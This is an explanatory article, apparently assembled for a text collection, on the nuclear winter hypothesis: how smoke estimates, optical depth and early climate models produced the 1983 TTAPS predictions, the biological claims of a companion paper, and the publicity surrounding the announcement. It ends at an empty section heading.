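# The 1990 nuclear winter controversy: the original models, their revision and the press coverage

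## What is nuclear winter, and how would it come about?

Nuclear winter is a severe and lasting cooling of the Earth's surface that could follow a nuclear war, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight. Five American scientists, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, presented the idea to the public in 1983 and are usually called TTAPS, after their initials. They calculated that a large war could cool the continents to below freezing for months. Later models mostly found less cooling, and in January 1990 the same five published a review that revised their figures but kept their main conclusion. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) reviewed the literature in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* and found that by 1994, when research had all but stopped, nobody had disproved the central claim that a nuclear exchange could fundamentally alter the climate.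 Many people nevertheless came to believe that science had refuted the idea.

Nuclear winter is the cooling that smoke from fires would cause after a nuclear war. Heat and blast from weapons exploding over targets would start fires, and the burning fuel would give off smoke. Part of the smoke would be soot, or black carbon, which is dark and absorbs sunlight strongly. Rain would wash some of the smoke out at once. The rest would rise, spread around the hemisphere, dim the daylight and cool the land. Toon was still explaining this process to audiences in October 2026, according to the announcement of a Stanford University lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Every step is uncertain, and Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, described scientists as divided over the result.

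### From target to smoke

The quantity of smoke is a product of a few numbers. The committee behind the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that the US Congress ordered, borrows its formula from research on burning vegetation:

emissions = area burned × fuel per unit area × fraction of that fuel that burns × emission factor

The emission factor is the mass of smoke, or of soot alone, that each kilogram of burnt fuel gives off.

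The choice of targets largely determines how much area burns and what fuel is on it. A warhead over a missile silo in open country burns grass or forest, if anything, while one over a port burns warehouses and oil tanks. Pittock and colleagues (1986), in *Physical and Atmospheric Effects*, the first volume of an international assessment, judged that the effects of the smoke depended more on the number of explosions over cities and industrial centres than on any other assumption about the war. People would decide that number during a crisis, so physics cannot predict it. Even if the number of warheads were known, the area burned would be uncertain, because several might burn the same ground. Levi and Rothman, in *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 *Physics Today* article, pointed out that 60 warheads might fall on Moscow alone, and they allowed for a fourfold overlap at the low end of their estimate.

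The fireball of a one-megaton explosion (a megaton, Mt, is the energy of one million tonnes of TNT) radiates most of its heat over about ten seconds. Wood and plastic can catch fire when they receive around 10 kilowatts per square metre, ten times the heat of a sunny day, though hills, haze and buildings block some of the heat. The blast wave then breaks gas lines and electrical equipment, which starts more fires, but it can also blow out flames or bury the fuel in rubble. The fire at Nagasaki covered only about a quarter of the area burned at Hiroshima. Researchers attribute this to less fuel, more firebreaks and the shelter of the terrain.

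A firestorm forms when many fires merge and a single column of hot air rises over the middle, drawing in wind from every side. It consumes nearly everything within it and can send smoke very high. A conflagration has a front that moves with the wind. Researchers derived rough conditions for a firestorm from the wartime fires: about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres. The National Academies committee knew of no climate study that had applied these conditions, and most studies assume a firestorm at every detonation.

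That assumption is open to question because estimates of fuel differ widely. In 1983 TTAPS assumed 100 kilograms per square metre for city centres and 30 for the rest of the urban area. Bush and colleagues inventoried American cities in 1991 and found an average of only 14 to 21, although industrial districts had about 44. Hamburg, which burned in a firestorm in 1943, held roughly 150. On these figures, much of an American city would fall short of the firestorm condition. More recent modelling weakens this objection, however, because it suggests that smoke from less intense fires can also reach great heights.

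Only a few per cent of the burnt fuel turns into smoke, and how black the smoke is depends on what is burning. Pittock and colleagues estimate that soot makes up about 10% of the smoke from vegetation, a quarter to a third of the smoke from the wood and paper in cities, and half or more of the smoke from oil, plastics and asphalt. Nobody has measured the smoke from fires as large as those a nuclear war would start, so researchers extrapolate from laboratory fires and deliberate burns in forests.

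Cloud and rain remove smoke from the air, a process called scavenging. It begins inside the plume, where moist air rises over the fire, cools and condenses, and black rain may fall, as it did at Hiroshima. Pure soot takes up water poorly, but real smoke particles carry other substances that may help droplets capture them. If a droplet evaporates, it releases its particles again. Studies in the mid-1980s assumed that 30–50% of the smoke would disappear on the first day, which Pittock and colleagues called "a major uncertainty in all current assessments". Four decades later, the National Academies committee still listed removal by rain and cloud as a major unknown.

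None of these uncertainties is enormous on its own, but multiplied together they are. Levi and Rothman gave these ranges for the outer districts of cities, the largest source of smoke in their estimate: 57,000 to 228,000 square kilometres burned, 10 to 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, 1–4% of the fuel becoming fine smoke, and 50–100% of the smoke surviving the early rain. Area, fuel and smoke yield each vary fourfold, and the rain factor twofold. The four low values multiply to about 3 teragrams of smoke (a teragram, Tg, is one million tonnes), and the four high values to about 365 Tg, or 128 times as much.

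The four factors are unlikely to all be extreme at once, so Levi and Rothman treated every value within each factor's range as equally probable and calculated the spread of the product. For city centres, outer districts and forests combined, the result was 4 to 318 Tg, still an eightyfold range.

### Height, and why it matters

Smoke can stay in the atmosphere for a week or for years, depending on how high it rises. The troposphere, the lowest layer, reaches up to 7 or 8 kilometres at the poles and 16 to 18 at the equator. Its air gets colder with height, so warm air from below keeps rising and mixing, clouds form, and rain removes particles from the air. Particles that take up water last about a week there.

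The stratosphere lies above it and extends to about 50 kilometres. Ozone in this layer absorbs sunlight and makes the air warmer with height, and warm air on top of cooler air resists mixing. The stratosphere is also too dry for rain, so fine particles leave it mainly by sinking slowly. The National Academies committee puts their typical lifetime there at one to several years.

Most fires do not lift smoke that high by their own heat. Levi and Rothman give typical plume heights of 1 to 5 kilometres for forest fires and 1 to 7 for urban ones, with firestorms as the exception. Estimates for the Hamburg plume run from 9 to 13 kilometres. Large, hot fires with plenty of fuel send smoke higher, while strong wind keeps it lower by mixing cool air into the column. Water vapour gives off heat as it condenses, which can lift a plume by several kilometres, but condensation also produces rain that removes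 smoke.

Smoke that stops below the stratosphere may still reach it through self-lofting, in which soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the smoke with it. Satellites observed this in 2020, when smoke from the Australian wildfires climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March. Self-lofting varies with the season because it needs sunlight. In one early simulation that Levi and Rothman describe, it multiplied the smoke left after three weeks by ten in July and by three in January.

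How fast and how high the smoke rises also depends on how black it is. Yu and colleagues (2021) reproduced the rise of the Australian smoke by assuming that about 2.5% of it was black carbon. Some recent simulations of nuclear war assume pure black carbon, which would climb faster and higher. The wildfires confirm the mechanism, but its strength after a war is uncertain because the composition of smoke from a burning city is not well established.

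### Spread and dimming

Winds would carry the smoke through much of the Northern Hemisphere within a few weeks, first in dense patches and later in a more even layer. To work out how dark it would be underneath, scientists use the optical depth (τ), a measure of how much a layer dims light. The smoke's extinction, in square metres per gram, is the area of sunlight that each gram blocks by absorbing or scattering the light. The optical depth is the extinction multiplied by the mass of smoke above each square metre of ground. When the sun is overhead, the share of the direct beam that gets through is e^(−τ), where e is about 2.718.

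As an illustration with round numbers, not based on any particular war, suppose that 200 Tg of smoke spreads evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, whose area is about 2.55 × 10¹⁴ square metres, and that each gram has an extinction cross-section of 5 square metres.

- Smoke above each square metre: 2 × 10¹⁴ g ÷ 2.55 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 0.8 g
- Optical depth: 0.78 × 5 ≈ 3.9
- Share of the direct beam that gets through: e^(−3.9) ≈ 2%

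With half the smoke the optical depth is about 2, and 14% gets through. Halving the smoke has let in seven times as much direct light. The same sum for the two ends of Levi and Rothman's range shows how much hangs on the estimate of smoke:

| Smoke (Tg) | Grams per square metre | Optical depth | Direct beam that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.39 | 2.0 | 14% |
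| 200 | 0.78 | 3.9 | 2% |
| 318 | 1.25 | 6.2 | 0.2% |

The ground would be brighter than the last column suggests, because much of the light that smoke particles scatter still reaches it as a diffuse glow. Absorbed light, however, is lost. If each gram of smoke in the example absorbed as much light as falls on 2 square metres, the value Levi and Rothman attribute to TTAPS, about 21% of an overhead beam would survive absorption alone. Total daylight would then be between 2% and 21%. A low sun would make it darker, because its light takes a longer path through the smoke.

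Because direct sunlight falls exponentially as smoke thickens, the average also depends on how evenly the smoke is spread. If the same 200 Tg covered only half the hemisphere, that half would go almost completely dark, but the other half would keep all its sunlight, and the average direct beam would be 50% of normal instead of 2%. Beyond a certain thickness, extra smoke makes little difference because hardly any light is left to block. The properties of the particles are also uncertain. In dense smoke they collide and stick together, and Pittock and colleagues could not say whether this would generally strengthen or weaken their effect on light.

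### Why the ground cools

Sunlight arrives mostly at short wavelengths, and the ground gives off heat at much longer ones, as infrared radiation. Greenhouse gases let in most of the sunlight and trap much of the infrared. Fine smoke does roughly the reverse, absorbing sunlight high in the atmosphere, where the heat does little to warm the surface, and letting much of the infrared from the ground escape. Levi and Rothman call this an inverse greenhouse effect and illustrate it using a deliberately crude model with a surface, one layer of greenhouse gases and one layer of smoke.

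An average of 340 watts of sunlight reaches each square metre at the top of the atmosphere. Without smoke, 30% of this reflects to space and the ground absorbs the other 238 watts. For the planet to lose as much energy as it absorbs, the gas layer must send 238 watts out to space. It radiates equally in both directions, so it also sends 238 watts down. The ground therefore receives 476 watts in all and settles at 303 kelvin, or 30 °C.

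If a layer of smoke above the gases absorbs all the sunlight, it takes in 340 watts and radiates half of that straight back to space. Only the other 170 watts reach the ground, which cools to 234 kelvin (−39 °C), the temperature at which it radiates as much as it receives. If the smoke lies below the gases instead, they trap much of the heat it gives off, and the ground cools only to 282 kelvin (9 °C).

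These temperatures are not a forecast, because the model leaves out convection and treats smoke as perfectly black to sunlight and perfectly clear to infrared. But it does show that the smoke's height determines how strongly the surface cools, as well as for how long. Height had the same effect on the strength of the cooling in a more detailed calculation that Levi and Rothman cite, where the surface cooled by 32 °C with smoke spread evenly up to 10 kilometres and by 22 °C with most of it lower down. A thin, low layer might even warm the ground slightly.

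Land cools within days, while the ocean cools slowly because it stores so much heat. The season of the war also matters, because there is more sunlight to lose in summer and much of the northern land is already cold in winter.

### Two kinds of climate model

A one-dimensional model follows a single vertical column of air representing the global average. The computer divides the column into layers and calculates how much sunlight each one absorbs, how much infrared it gives off, and when warm air at the bottom begins to rise. TTAPS used such a model in 1983. The model leaves out winds, regional differences and the moderating effect of the ocean, and it assumes the smoke is evenly spread from the first day.

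Some of these omissions exaggerate the cooling. Sea air would warm real continents, especially near the coasts, and gaps between the early patches of smoke would let light through. Other omissions understate the danger, because the column model could not simulate smoke drifting, heating up and rising above the rain, or show how a cooler surface might suppress the rain that would otherwise have removed the smoke.

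A general circulation model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and calculates wind, temperature and moisture in each box, sometimes with an ocean model underneath. It can show how conditions differ between Kansas and coastal Portugal, or between January and July. The earliest versions for nuclear winter did not fully simulate how smoke and wind affect each other. Two held the smoke in place and calculated how the winds would change, while a third moved the smoke on ordinary winds that the smoke did not alter.

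Low resolution was another weakness. A model at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the mid-1980s used boxes of 4 degrees of latitude by 5 of longitude, with two layers in the troposphere. Each box was more than 400 kilometres from north to south, too large to resolve a burning city, its plume or the clouds above it. Grids have since become much finer, but the National Academies committee still found that many models represented smoke particles too simply.

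Neither kind of model usually simulates the fires themselves. Researchers instead assume the quantity of smoke, its blackness and its starting height, and Scouras and colleagues found that some studies leave out the war and start with smoke already in the air. A better climate model can therefore correct the estimated cooling from a given cloud of smoke, but it does not reduce the eightyfold uncertainty about the cloud's size. Groups at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have since simulated the fires as well, in 2018 and 2020, and current disputes are largely about the fuel in their simulated cities and how high the smoke rises.

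## What did the studies of 1982 and 1983 claim?

Before 1982 nobody had quantified the effect of smoke from a nuclear war on sunlight or climate. In 1975 a National Academy of Sciences panel had examined a war of 10,000 Mt, but it concentrated on fallout, dust and the ozone layer and ignored fires. According to scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War* (1985), the panel reasoned that dust from a war would have little effect on the global climate because great volcanic eruptions had thrown up a lot of dust without changing it much.

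### Twilight at noon

In 1982 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sponsored a new inquiry for its journal *Ambio* into the consequences of nuclear war. The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks reviewed the effects on the atmosphere. The journal's advisers supplied the war scenario, in which almost 15,000 warheads with a total yield of about 5,750 Mt explode. Some 5,000 of them hit about 1,100 cities, including every city of more than 100,000 people in NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Another 6,600 hit military targets, and 3,100 hit industry and energy supplies.

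Crutzen and Birks were reworking the older estimates of ozone loss and smog when they realised that the fires might matter more. They assumed that a million square kilometres of forest would burn and estimated the smoke. In *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War* (1982), they estimated that noon sunlight at the ground would fall by at least half, and possibly to less than a hundredth of normal. They did not estimate the smoke from burning cities and oil stores, but suggested that these might produce more than the forests.

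Crutzen and Birks gave no temperatures. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) points out that they did not say whether the smoke would cool the surface or warm it. That depends on the smoke's height, among other things, so someone had to use a climate model to calculate the effect of the darkness.

### From volcanoes to burning cities

The five members of TTAPS already had suitable models from their work on volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and dust storms on Mars. Sagan recalled in *Parade* magazine that the cooling they calculated for major eruptions, usually a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. Turco had also studied the effects of nuclear weapons for many years. The group was reassessing the Academy's 1975 findings when it heard about Crutzen and Birks's work on smoke, and it added smoke to its study. Turco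 coined the phrase "nuclear winter", according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*.

The agreement with volcanoes supports only part of the calculation, the models' treatment of fine particles high in the atmosphere. It could not test the amount of smoke from a burning city, and the cooling that TTAPS predicted was dozens of times larger than any cooling the models had been checked against.

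Almost a hundred scientists discussed the work at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983, and *Science* published it on 23 December. The paper combined three models. A war scenario set the number, size and targets of the explosions. A second model tracked the dust and smoke particles as the clouds aged. The third, the one-dimensional climate model, calculated light levels and temperatures from the particles.

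TTAPS ran several dozen wars, from 100 to 25,000 Mt. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article for the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, described five of them:

| Case | Total yield (Mt) | Explosions | Yield on cities and industry | Yield exploded at the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% | 57% |
| 11. Military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% | 50% |
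| 14. Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 16. Military targets only, "severe" | 5,000 | 700 | 0% | 100% |
| 17. Military targets and cities, "severe" | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% | 63% |

The "severe" cases use less favourable values for the uncertain quantities, though ones TTAPS still considered plausible. In these cases, each megaton raises 150,000 tonnes of fine dust into the upper atmosphere, six times as much as in case 11. Cases 11 and 16 assume that nothing catches fire. Sagan called this assumption highly conservative. It is hardly realistic, but it shows what dust could do without smoke.

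### The smoke and dust of the baseline war

In the baseline war, 1,000 Mt explode over cities and industry and 4,000 Mt over military targets. The surface bursts, 2,850 Mt in all, throw up 960 Tg of dust, although only a fraction of it is both fine enough and high enough to stay in the stratosphere. The fires produce about 225 Tg of smoke. Levi and Rothman broke down most of that total (long smouldering fires supply the rest):

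| | Forests | City centres | Outer districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (km²) | 500,000 | 12,000 | 228,000 |
| Fuel burned (kg per m²) | 5 | 100 | 15 |
| Share of burnt fuel that becomes fine smoke | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Share of smoke left after the first rain | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Smoke (Tg) | 81 | 14 | 115 |

Multiplying the figures in each column gives its last line. For the outer districts, 2.28 × 10¹¹ square metres at 15 kilograms per square metre gives 3.4 × 10¹² kilograms of burnt fuel. Of this, 4.5% becomes smoke, and rain removes a quarter of the smoke, leaving 115 Tg. The city centres contribute little despite their dense fuel, because TTAPS assigned them only 5% of the urban area and assumed that firestorms there would emit less smoke and lose half of it to rain.

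Two of these areas look too large. To burn 240,000 square kilometres of city, the attackers would have to spread their 1,000 Mt evenly over virtually every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed world. Levi and Rothman kept the figure as an upper limit and called it very improbable. The forest figure looks even less realistic, because TTAPS assumed that the country around military targets was as wooded as the continent as a whole, while most American missile silos stand among fields or prairie. One detailed study that Levi and Rothman cite found that, even at the most flammable time of year, an attack of 4,100 Mt outside the cities would burn at most 70,000 square kilometres of forest, a seventh of what TTAPS assumed.

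Before the paper appeared, scientists at Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, reviewed a TTAPS draft in an internal study dated 15 August 1983, *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* (Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues, 1983). The draft assumed a 10,000 Mt war, with about 350 Tg of smoke from ordinary urban fires and another 40 Tg from firestorms. The reviewers thought that the fuel might be half as dense as TTAPS assumed and the smoke yield as little as a tenth. They doubted that firestorms would carry smoke to the upper troposphere and stratosphere. They also saw reasons why the effect might be larger, for instance that more of the fuel might burn or that rain might remove the smoke more slowly.

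For their own scenario, a 5,300 Mt war, Tarter and colleagues chose a figure of 150 Tg of urban smoke, which was uncertain "by a factor of at least 5 or more". They still expected land in the middle latitudes to cool by 5 to 30 °C, depending on its distance from the sea, and described their results as qualitatively similar to those of other groups. The study was not meant to circulate outside the laboratory, so it was not written to alarm the public.

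### How dark, how cold and for how long

*Nuclear Winter* (TTAPS, 1983) reports in its abstract that many of the modelled wars of several thousand megatons reduce average light over the hemisphere to a few per cent of normal. The smoke in the table above has an absorption optical depth of 1.6, so it lets through a fifth of direct sunlight when the sun is overhead, but only about 4% when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Scattering and dust reduce the light further.

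Sagan compared this to the light beneath a dense overcast and noted that many plants can barely make as much food as they use in such light. It might be too dark to see at midday for more than a week under the thickest smoke, in the northern middle latitudes. In the severe war of 10,000 Mt, the average light across the hemisphere falls to about 0.1% of normal, which is too little for any photosynthesis.

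Land temperatures can reach −15 to −25 °C in the same group of wars. These figures are temperatures, not falls in temperature, and the two are easily confused in accounts of the paper. In the baseline war, the temperature falls by 30 to 35 °C, mostly within about 20 days. By comparison, an ice age is typically about 10 °C colder than the climate before it, though it lasts for thousands of years.

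The TTAPS model had no seasons, so it could not distinguish a war in July from one in January. It started every run from the average temperature of northern land over all latitudes and seasons, which is much cooler than a July day in Kansas or Ukraine. The same fall from a summer temperature would end well above −25 °C, while a war in January would start from a temperature already below the average.

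In the baseline war, the land stays below freezing for more than a month and is still colder than normal after a year. Smoke causes the deep cold of the first weeks, and dust prolongs the cooling. Most of the smoke starts in the troposphere, where TTAPS assumed rain would remove it at about the usual rate, within weeks. Much of the fine dust rises with the fireballs into the stratosphere and can stay there for over a year. When TTAPS modelled a war with only air bursts, and therefore no dust, the temperature recovered sooner. With dust but no smoke, it fell by at most 7 °C but was still several degrees below normal after 300 days.

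### The 100 Mt attack on cities

The most surprising run used only 2% of the baseline's explosive power. It assumed that a thousand 100-kiloton warheads exploded in the air over city centres, with no surface bursts, forest fires or burning suburbs. The smoke still had an average optical depth above 2 for weeks, and the land stayed below freezing for months, "even in summer", in the words of the full abstract. Sagan soon based much of his argument for a threshold on this case.

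The severity comes from the smoke, roughly 135 Tg, or about 60% as much as in the baseline war. The choice of targets explains part of this amount, since in the baseline a megaton on a city produces 0.15 Tg of smoke and a megaton on a military target only 0.02 Tg. But at the baseline's city rate, 100 Mt would produce only about 15 Tg. The other 120 Tg come from changed assumptions.

Levi and Rothman found that for the city attack TTAPS doubled the density of fuel in city centres, doubled the share of the urban area counted as centre, and more than doubled the net yield of smoke, mainly by assuming that less of it would burn up or rain out. Together these changes raised the smoke almost tenfold. In the notes to his list of cases, Sagan divided the increase differently, keeping the burnt fuel in city centres at 100 kilograms per square metre and tripling the share of it that ends up as smoke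 in the air, from 1.1% to 3.3%.

A total of 135 Tg of smoke would cause a nuclear winter, but 15 Tg would not. If each gram of smoke removes the light falling on 5 square metres, 15 Tg spread over the Northern Hemisphere has an optical depth of 0.3 and lets through about 75% of direct sunlight. With 135 Tg, the optical depth is 2.6 and only 7% gets through.

TTAPS chose a high value at each step, so the result is an extreme case rather than a scaled-down version of the baseline. None of the changes is absurd, since city centres do hold more fuel than suburbs and an attacker could aim at them alone. The war is small in megatons, but Levi and Rothman calculated that its fires would cover a tenth of the urban area of about 1,000 cities, with a total population of more than 500 million. If the targets were 100 major cities, as Sagan described them, each would need about 240 square kilometres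 of densely built centre, some four times the area of Manhattan.

### The caveats, and what they did to the numbers

In the second sentence of the abstract, TTAPS called the results "necessarily imprecise", citing the wide range of possible wars and the uncertain physical parameters. They then described the most probable effects as serious, which was easier to remember than the caveat. Both statements fairly represent the calculations.

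The climate model was a single column of air over a surface with no heat capacity. Such a surface has no stored heat to release when the sunlight stops, so its temperature depends entirely on the energy arriving at that moment. Robock and colleagues explain that TTAPS meant the column to represent the middle of a continent, where the assumption of no heat capacity is most accurate. The assumption is badly wrong for a whole hemisphere, because much of it is ocean.

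To account for this, TTAPS ran the model again with water as the surface. Comparing the two runs, it estimated that the oceans would reduce the fall in temperature by about 30% in the middle of continents and about 70% near coasts. A fall of 35 °C would become about 25 °C in the interior and 10 °C near the coast. The famous temperatures of −15 to −25 °C therefore apply to a planet without oceans, and the same paper gave the estimates needed to correct them.

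In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan also estimated that the winds would reduce the cooling by about 30%, enough to turn a fall of 40 °C into one of 30 °C. He left this correction out of the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety". Such a margin may be reasonable in engineering, but a best estimate of the temperature should include the correction.

Sagan also left out two effects that would have made his case stronger. The model assumed that rain removed particles at every height in the troposphere, although the upper part may be very dry. It also did not account for smoke warming the air above a cold surface, which would almost stop vertical mixing. Soot and dust might then stay up much longer than TTAPS had calculated, conceivably for more than a year. Sagan acknowledged that a three-dimensional calculation was needed. In 1983 nobody could say whether these omissions were larger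 than the ones that favored his case, so they could not be assumed to cancel out.

### From temperature to survival

TTAPS said little about whether people would survive. Besides the cold and dark, they estimated that a 5,000 Mt war would expose people in the northern middle latitudes, far from any target, to up to 50 rads of external radiation from fallout, and probably at least as much again from contaminated food and water. They expected the explosions to damage the ozone layer, which would let in more ultraviolet light once the smoke had cleared. They also thought the heated clouds might carry smoke and radioactivity into the Southern Hemisphere. Their abstract ends by warning that these effects together "could pose a serious threat to human survivors and to other species".

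The claim about human extinction comes from a companion paper in the same issue of *Science*, *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (Ehrlich, Harte, Harwell and colleagues, 1983). Its twenty authors included Sagan but were mostly biologists and ecologists. They expected farms and natural ecosystems to produce very little for a year or more, and survivors to face hunger, frost, darkness and nearly lethal doses of radiation. They thought a large fraction of all animal, plant and microbial species might die out, and the human population might fall to prehistoric levels or below. They wrote that extinction of the human species "cannot be excluded".

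Saying that an outcome cannot be excluded is a weak claim, because it means only that too little is known to rule the outcome out, and it gives no probability. *Could wildlife survive a nuclear winter*, a comment addressed to conservationists, reported the paper's closing lines, which made the claim conditional on darkness and cold enveloping the entire planet. The TTAPS column model could not show whether they would, since it did not include latitude. TTAPS calculated temperatures with this model, while Ehrlich and colleagues presented their conclusions as the consensus of a meeting.

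People soon conflated the two papers. NASA's catalogue summary of the TTAPS paper ends with the expectation that many species, "including humans, may not survive the war", a stronger claim than the paper's own abstract makes.

The prediction of mass starvation was more modest than the predictions about temperature and extinction, and it has better support. Sagan quoted an estimate from two colleagues that a cooling of 12 to 15 °C would by itself wipe out wheat and maize production in the United States, even if farms and transport kept working. A cooling of 1 °C would nearly eliminate Canadian wheat. American cities held about a week's food, and many countries far from the war imported much of theirs. On these figures, half the cooling in the TTAPS baseline case would still have ruined the northern harvest, at least if the war came before or during the growing season.

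### The first models with winds and oceans

In August 1983, before the TTAPS paper was published, two groups presented results from more elaborate models at a conference on nuclear war in Erice, Sicily.

In *Nuclear War* (1983), Michael MacCracken of Livermore starts with nearly the same amount of smoke as the TTAPS baseline, 150 Tg from cities and 57 Tg from forests. The smoke rises from the Ohio River basin, the south-western United States, the Rhine Valley and Moscow. A transport model then moves it around the globe and rains it out, using winds and rainfall simulated by a three-dimensional model for an ordinary January. After three days the average optical depth over the hemisphere is 3.8, almost exactly the TTAPS value, but most of the hemisphere has no smoke over it, and in some large regions the optical depth exceeds 20. By day 30 the average is down to about 1, and the smoke is still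 patchy.

MacCracken concluded that the one-dimensional approach overestimates the average effect on the hemisphere, because patchy smoke blocks less sunlight in total than an even layer.

He next ran a column model much like that of TTAPS, except that its surface could store heat, and changed one assumption at a time:

| What the air contains | Removal of smoke by rain | Surface | Largest change in temperature |
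|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, dust and gases | Normal | Land | −30 °C |
| Smoke, dust and gases | Slowed | Land | −60 °C |
| Smoke, dust and gases | Slowed further | Land | −70 °C |
| Smoke, dust and gases, no clouds | Slowed | Land | −80 °C |
| Smoke, dust and gases | Slowed | Ocean | −3 °C |
| Dust and gases only | – | Land | −7 °C |

The first line agrees well with TTAPS. The others show how much the results depend on rain, and how limited a column model is for a planet that is mostly water. MacCracken slowed the rain by multiplying it by e^(−τ/3), where τ is the local optical depth, so smoke with an optical depth of 3 would cut rainfall by 63%. He guessed this factor from how rainfall varies with sunlight today.

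He then used a two-dimensional climate model with bands of 10 degrees of latitude and nine layers up to about 35 kilometres. Each band contained both land and sea, and the smoke spread north and south according to the transport results. Land in the northern middle latitudes now cooled by 10 to 15 °C within days to a week, more in the interior and less near the sea. Slowing the rain increased the maximum cooling only slightly but made the cold last far longer. After three months the cooling was almost as great as after ten days with normal rain. The model's own rainfall fell by about 25% over land and 20% over the sea, much less than the guess implied, although the rain also became shallower and so less able to reach the smoke.

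MacCracken's summary was milder than that of TTAPS. He said that a summer war would make summer in the middle latitudes dark and winter-like, that a winter war would make the winter somewhat more severe, and that the Southern Hemisphere might see relatively little direct effect. Robock and colleagues list his work with the early general circulation models and say that his model was similar to the Soviet one. But by his own description, he used a three-dimensional model for the winds that carried the smoke, not for the temperatures.

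Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow, ran the first three-dimensional climate simulation of the effects of nuclear war. They published their results in English in September 1983. *Об одном вычислительном эксперименте, моделирующем климатические последствия ядерной войны* ("On a computational experiment modelling the climatic consequences of nuclear war"; Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, 1984), the corresponding Russian article, reached its journal on 21 September 1983. They joined a version of a 1971 American atmospheric model to a simple model of the upper ocean. The atmosphere had two layers, reaching up to about 12 kilometres, and its grid boxes measured 12 degrees of latitude (more than 1,300 kilometres) by 15 degrees of longitude. They ran the model once, for 400 days, with sunlight fixed at its annual average and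 smoke that did not move with the winds.

In this run, the land froze despite the ocean, with temperatures far below zero across the Northern Hemisphere for up to a year. The heated air also set up a circulation that could carry smoke across the equator. A column model could not have produced either result. The run was good evidence that oceans would not necessarily prevent a nuclear winter, if its assumptions about the smoke were correct.

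Goure (1986), in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, reports that Aleksandrov and Stenchikov misused a TTAPS figure for the light that smoke and dust remove from a direct beam. The figure covered both scattering and absorption, but they entered it as absorption alone, which made the absorption three times too strong. Stenchikov and P. Carl of the East German Academy of Sciences did not replace the optical depth of 7 with 2.2 until 1985. A direct beam retains about 0.1% of its strength at an optical depth of 7 and 11% at 2.2. Robock and colleagues give the smoke in the run as 150 Tg, while MacCracken, whom Goure cites, judged that the error was equivalent to about 1,000 Tg.

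Goure wrote for the Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the US military, and set out to show that Soviet work on nuclear winter was largely propaganda. His judgement of motives therefore deserves caution, but the error itself is a matter of arithmetic. He did credit the run with giving the first three-dimensional view, though a coarse one.

Goure and the Soviet side disagree about how independent the Soviet work was. Alexander Tarko, a Russian scientist, wrote in *About the History and Modeling of Nuclear Winter* that Soviet and American scientists obtained their forecasts "simultaneously and independently". According to Goure, Aleksandrov had the TTAPS estimates by April 1983 or earlier and used them, along with Crutzen and Birks's figure of a million square kilometres of burning forest. Both accounts can be partly right, since the Soviet team ran its own climate simulation but did not make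 its own estimate of the smoke.

MacCracken also borrowed his smoke estimates, explaining that he wanted to compare climate results and had not evaluated the emissions separately. Sagan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that half a dozen calculations had confirmed the finding. Other models did produce severe cooling from large amounts of black smoke, but the early runs mostly shared the same assumptions about how much smoke there would be. *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, written by Livermore scientists, therefore called the agreement "somewhat deceptive".

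## How was the finding announced, and what policies were argued from it?

TTAPS showed their results to other scientists in private before announcing them, but they announced them before their paper was out. A short abstract had mentioned the work in November 1982, according to Goure. The main events all fell in 1983:

- 22–26 April: almost 100 scientists review the work at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where 40 biologists consider what the cold and dark would do to living things.
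- 30 October: *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, prints Sagan's article "The Nuclear Winter".
- 31 October and 1 November: scientists present the findings at a public conference in Washington, "The World After Nuclear War".
- 23 December: *Science* publishes the TTAPS paper and its biological companion.

Sagan's policy article in *Foreign Affairs* also came out in December.

*Parade* reached more than 10 million Americans, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. The cover showed a half-darkened globe and the question of whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. Sagan, who had presented the television series *Cosmos*, was one of the best-known scientists in the country. His fame had helped the group even before the announcement. Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director feared antagonising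 the Reagan administration. Pollack telephoned Sagan, who persuaded the director to drop his objections. David Grinspoon, a planetary scientist who knew all five authors, writes that Sagan was not a major contributor to the science. But the public associated nuclear winter mainly with him, and people's feelings about him affected how they judged the work.

The organisers of the Washington conference had also hired a public relations firm, Porter & Novelli. *Nuclear Winter: How Much Do We Really Know?* (1985), a hostile article in the American magazine *Reason*, dates the hiring to April 1983, the month of the closed review. It puts the cost of the whole campaign at $100,000, a figure that Jack Porter, the firm's chairman, had given to a newsletter for science writers. Accounts of what the firm itself earned may differ. Porter described efforts to get the story into *Parade* and onto the Phil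 Donahue television show. He had worried that the American invasion of Grenada, a few days before the conference, would crowd out the story, but he thought the invasion had helped, because the military restricted coverage and reporters came home looking for something else to write about.

### Publicity before publication

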